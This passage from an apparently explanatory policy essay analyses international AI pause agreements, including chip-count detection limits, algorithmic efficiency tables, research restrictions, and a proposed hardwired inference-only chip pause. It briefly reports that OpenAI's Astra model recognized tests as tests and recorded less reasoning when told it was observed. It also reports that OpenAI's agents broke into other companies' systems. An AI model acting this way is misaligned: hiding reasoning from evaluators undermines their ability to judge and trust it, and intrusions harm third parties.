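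They also don't cover what happens after a violation is discovered, which is a serious omission for an agreement that relies on enforcement. In North Korea's case, fourteen years passed between the first discrepancy and broad sanctions.

### Training times and falling thresholds

How much a detection limit of 10,000 chips matters depends on what fewer chips could do. Suppose each one performs 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second. Then

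*training time in seconds = total FLOP / (number of chips × 4 × 10<sup>14</sup>)*

The table applies this to 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, the threshold at which the MIRI draft forbids training. The later columns assume that the computation needed for the same capability falls by two-thirds each year.

| Chips | Now | After two years | After four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3 days | 8 hours | 51 minutes |
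| 1,000 | 29 days | 3 days | 9 hours |
| 100 | 289 days | 32 days | 4 days |
| 16 | 5 years | 201 days | 22 days |

Scher and colleagues assume chips that work two and a half times as fast, so their training times are shorter.

Satellites can reliably find clusters of 10,000 chips or more, but a cluster of 1,000 could finish a forbidden training run in about a month. Two years later, 100 chips could produce an equally capable model in about the same time, so inspectors would be looking for a site a hundredth of the size they can reliably find.

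The same formula explains why the MIRI draft requires owners to register any cluster larger than 16 chips. Sixteen chips would take 18 days to reach 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, where training must be reported and monitored, and about five years to reach 10<sup>24</sup>, where it is banned. After four years of the same algorithmic progress, an unregistered cluster of that size could train a model as capable as the banned one in about three weeks. The drafters would have to lower both limits repeatedly to keep the rule equally strict.

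*A Narrow Path* and a separate plan by the physicist Anthony Aguirre would set a much higher limit, forbidding training only above 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. Even 100,000 chips would take about nine and a half months to reach that limit, which would give satellites and spies plenty of time to detect them. But the limit allows a thousand times as much training computation as the MIRI draft. It also only postpones the problem of small clusters, because at the same rate of progress, a capability that needs 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP today would need 10<sup>24</sup> in a little over six years.

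Smaller clusters also weaken the threat of punishment. To deter violations, the penalty has to grow as the chance of detection falls. But governments would find it harder to justify sanctions or an air strike over 100 chips in a university basement, especially if the host government could truthfully say it had not known about them.

### Restricting research as well as chips

If better algorithms undo a limit on chips, an agreement also has to slow the research that produces those algorithms. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) examines how governments could check that the research had stopped. He cites a study that found researchers had developed about half of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two widely used models, using less than 8 H100-equivalents. The 16-chip rule would not cover clusters that small, and Scher knows of no method that could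 reliably find them all.

An idea tested on eight chips may not work in a frontier model. Developers report that many promising ideas fail in larger experiments, and the benefit of some of the most important innovations depends on the size of the training run. A secret project would therefore need more chips to find out which of its ideas were useful, and using them would make it easier to notice. How many more chips it would need is uncertain, since researchers disagree about how much a shortage of computation limits their work.

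Scher lists 28 measures that might help governments watch the thousands or tens of thousands of people with skills relevant to frontier AI. Governments could pay whistleblowers, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does. The commission gives informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Auditors could work permanently inside AI companies, like the inspectors the United States has stationed at every nuclear power plant since 1978. An AI system could read a company's code and report only suspected violations, which would protect the company's other secrets.

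Many of these measures would work much better on a company that has declared itself than on a secret government project. Scher warns that some are not ready and others may prove undesirable on closer inspection. His list includes lie detectors, though scientists have not established that polygraphs are reliable for screening staff.

Making the research illegal might achieve more than any of these measures, because companies would stop funding it and most scientists would not want to risk prison. Scher guesses that total research effort would fall to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level. He calls the figure speculative, and it may not apply to a state that secretly pays its scientists to continue.

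AI systems that do research themselves could make secret projects harder to find, because a project could run many copies of a model, perhaps on ordinary computers, instead of employing scientists whom a government can question. Automation could also make research in declared companies easier to supervise, because few people would object on privacy grounds if inspectors read everything an AI researcher wrote.

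### When companies and copies get in the way of a bargain

Governments sign agreements, but private companies do most frontier training, and a limit that benefits a country may still hurt its companies. WKAR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (2026) reports that smaller developers oppose a freeze because it would preserve the leaders' advantage. David Bellamy, who works at an institute backed by the United Arab Emirates, estimates that the institute's model is about six months behind those of OpenAI and Anthropic. He expects that whoever has the strongest model would dominate the market under a freeze.

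The leading companies have trouble restraining themselves too. After OpenAI's agents broke into other companies' systems in July, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said developers might have to slow down, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). But 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* notes that OpenAI's safety rules, as revised in 2025, allow it to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar protections. Companies that agree to slow down together risk legal trouble. WKAR reports that four customers have sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging an illegal deal to slow AI development.

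A government can bind all its own companies at once, but private developers make reciprocity between governments less reliable. If a Californian company secretly trained a forbidden model, the Chinese government would have to judge whether the US government had approved it, missed it or chosen not to look. Resuming Chinese training would punish many people who had kept the rules, and ignoring the breach would encourage more. The CFC-11 episode was much easier to settle because the Chinese government gained little from foam manufacturers' use of the banned chemical.

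Copying also weakens a bargain because a country that can imitate the leaders' models already has much of what members could offer it. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six or seven months behind the United States and would be 13 or 14 months behind if it could not follow American work. Chinese developers learn from the outputs of American models, from published research, and from methods that American companies have shown to work.

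But followers have less to copy when the leaders stop. ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could slow down somewhat on its own without losing its lead. A follower that depends on copying may therefore gain less from cheating on a pause.

### How a pause can weaken with time

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) estimates how long this protection would last. It models two countries, a leader and a follower, that both stop improving their models but keep building data centres. The follower starts six months behind and initially owes 81 percent of its progress to the leader's work. If it secretly resumes development on the first day of the pause, it needs 12 months to reach the leader's frozen model. If it waits two years, when both countries have much more computing capacity, it needs only 5.7 months.

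The leader therefore has less time to notice and respond, so it needs more monitoring. Gan assumes that neither country will pay more for monitoring than it gains from the agreement. In his main example, monitoring reaches this limit after 18.9 months of pause, when the follower could catch up in less than 6.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to 31.8 months. Doubling the cost makes an agreement impossible from the start.

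The exact months mean little, because Gan chose many of the inputs for illustration. His model also counts only the money spent on monitoring, not the secrets inspectors might learn, so it may be too optimistic. The general mechanism is more convincing. If a pause on training lets training hardware grow without limit, cheating gets faster every year.

Two equally advanced countries have less protection against cheating, because a cheater can pull ahead without first catching up. In Gan's example, an agreement between them holds only if a cheater would need a lead of at least 6.9 months to gain a decisive advantage. If three months were enough, neither country would pay for the monitoring needed to deter the other. An agreement may therefore become harder to sustain as China catches up, even though both sides might see a more equal bargain as fairer.

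The extra hardware also matters when the pause ends. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) cites a warning from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that computing capacity left unused during an agreement could make development very fast once it ends. A government that foresees this has a reason to start preparing for the end of the pause as soon as the pause begins.

### One training run, many purposes

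Shared purpose would make inspection and bargaining less important, but governments disagree about what to fear from AI. Scher and colleagues justify a halt mainly by the danger of AI escaping human control, and add that a halt would also reduce many other risks. Citing those risks might broaden support, but a government worried about terrorists might want to restrict private developers while its own laboratories carried on. One worried about unemployment might care more about how companies use AI than about who trains it. Both could sign a declaration calling AI dangerous and still disagree about almost every rule.

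More evidence could bring governments' views closer, as it did with ozone. Scientists could measure chlorine in the stratosphere without affecting the result, but an AI model may behave differently when it is being tested. According to 80,000 Hours, researchers testing OpenAI's Astra model found that it recognized about half of the tests as tests. It also wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. The testers said they could not tell whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. Two governments could each interpret such results as support for what they already believed.

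The same AI training can lead to medicine, profit and weapons. The biological and chemical weapons conventions let a country keep its vaccines and pesticides while giving up anthrax and sarin. A limit on frontier training, however, has to apply before anyone knows what the finished model can do, so a government cannot keep the drug discovery and refuse only the cyberattacks. Its health ministry, finance ministry and army may all oppose the limit for different reasons.

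Judging an activity by its purpose, as those conventions do, also works poorly for loss of control, because a developer may cause it while trying to cure cancer. An AI norm would have to condemn well-intentioned work that has often been useful so far, which is much harder to stigmatize than germ warfare.

The norm is also less likely to hold when more developers have to share it. Suppose each developer able to train a dangerous model has a 99 percent chance of respecting the norm for a year, independently of the others. The chance that all of them respect it is about 95 percent with five developers and less than 1 percent with 500. Real developers influence one another, so the calculation is only rough, but a norm that could restrain a handful of companies might fail badly once hundreds of groups had the means to break it.

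### What is still scarce

These arguments are strongest for models that small groups can train, and no small group can train a frontier model yet. William Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, told Nautilus that OpenAI probably used more than 100,000 chips for four to six months to train Astra. He also claimed that OpenAI has more hardware than all of China. An operator would find it very hard to pass off a training run of that size as ordinary work.

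The supply of chips is concentrated too. Koopmanschap and Barten count only three manufacturers of the fast memory that AI chips need: SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. ASML has a monopoly on the most advanced lithography machines, which print the circuits, and it buys its mirrors from one German company, Zeiss. *AI breakout time*, a post on LessWrong, adds that officials can trace a $400 million machine much more easily than a $40,000 purchase.

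China is the country most likely to escape these controls. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* finds that Chinese hardware has improved greatly, but that Alibaba, ByteDance, Baidu and DeepSeek still rely mainly on Nvidia chips. Restrictions on chipmaking equipment raise the cost of mass-producing Chinese alternatives. Supply controls could therefore work for some years under an agreement, though China has strong reasons to shorten that period.

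### A pause built into the chips

In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and elsewhere published a working paper on using this concentration to separate harmless from dangerous uses. They propose a *hardwired pause*, in which factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models and instead make *inference-only* chips, which can run existing models but are impractical for training new ones. Three of the researchers, Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday, explain the proposal to the general public in *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA*. They think the pause could last a decade or longer.

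A chip can be limited to inference because training and inference work differently. Stratechery's *The Inference Shift* explains that training repeatedly changes a model's parameters, with the chips sharing their results before each new step. Inference leaves the parameters unchanged. An inference-only chip could lack some of the operations needed for training, or accept only approved models. In the strictest version, the manufacturer would build one model's parameters into the circuits, so the chip could never run another.

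Engineers are already working on such chips for other reasons. *Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates (2025)*, by researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and other institutions, proposes one to save energy. Developers replace their best models so often that a chip tied to one model soon loses its value. A pause would remove that drawback, because the approved models would stay current for years.

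If it worked, the plan would move AI out of Vaynman and Volpe's dead zone, because inspectors could examine the chip instead of everything its owner did with it. The plan would also largely stop the clock in Gan's model, since new data centres would no longer add to training capacity. And the leading countries could sell inference-only chips to poorer members without helping them break the agreement later, which O'Keefe feared ordinary chips would do.

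### Would the hardwired pause last ten years?

The existing chips are the first obstacle. Inference-only chips would take time to produce, and until then inspectors would have to make sure that millions of ordinary chips were not training frontier models. Fithian admits that the tools for this are still immature. In the English version of their article, published in Mint, he and his colleagues accept that the pause might fail if the count of chips is not complete enough.

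Fithian thinks a count of chips is feasible because businesses that buy expensive equipment record it to reduce their taxes. But Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that there are a million untraced chips, ten times as many as Astra needed. Most are probably scattered among many owners, who could not easily combine them. The problem would shrink as the old chips wore out or the authorities withdrew them.

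Better algorithms could cause more trouble by reducing the number of chips needed for training. Suppose it takes 100,000 chips about five months to train a model like Astra today. The next table shows how many chips could train an equally capable model in the same time ten years from now, for different rates of improvement in training efficiency.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Chips needed after ten years |
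|---|---|
| None | 100,000 |
| 12 percent | 32,000 |
| 26 percent | 10,000 |
| 50 percent | 1,700 |
| Threefold | 2 |

If training efficiency keeps tripling every year, two old chips would be enough. To keep the number at 10,000, where satellites are still useful, efficiency could improve by no more than about 26 percent a year, so research would have to slow to roughly a fifth of its current pace. Scher guesses that a legal ban would cut research effort to a tenth or less. That would be enough if progress slowed in proportion to effort and AI systems did not replace the missing scientists. The pause therefore depends on restricting research as well as chips. Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday do say that its length would depend on how fast training efficiency improves.

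Even if the decline were slower, an agreement would still have to account for ordinary computer chips. Koopmanschap and Barten analyze only specialized AI chips, but they expect better methods to allow more training on consumer hardware and across scattered sites. Stopping production of every chip capable of some training would damage industries that have little to do with frontier AI.

The plan also assumes that running an approved model is fairly safe. In January 2025, Caputo warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that rules based on the scale of training would miss gains from letting models reason for longer. ChinaTalk's *Ban the H20* likewise argues that inference is becoming central to improving AI. If a model solves a hard problem in 3 percent of attempts and someone can check the answers, 100 independent attempts have about a 95 percent chance of producing at least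 one solution. Cheap inference chips would make such repetition affordable, so a pause on training would slow the growth of capabilities but not stop it. The pause would still prevent the model from using its discoveries to train a more capable successor on the same chips.

Some beneficial research would suffer. The researchers would let scientists use training-capable chips for declared projects in internationally supervised facilities. This would preserve some of the medical benefits but bring back the problem of telling permitted from forbidden training, at least there. The companies that owned the approved models might also become protected monopolies, as the smaller developers fear, unless governments regulated their prices.

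The greatest assumption is that the United States and China both want to pause, provided each can be confident the other is pausing too. The Berkeley philosopher Wesley Holliday, another of the researchers, told Nautilus that they studied only this case. It matches the assurance game, in which inspection can be enough. If either government would still rather race while the other holds back, new chips would reduce its opportunities to cheat but wouldn't give it a reason to sign. Holliday thinks opinions could change quickly if AI-enabled cyberattacks started to cripple essential services.
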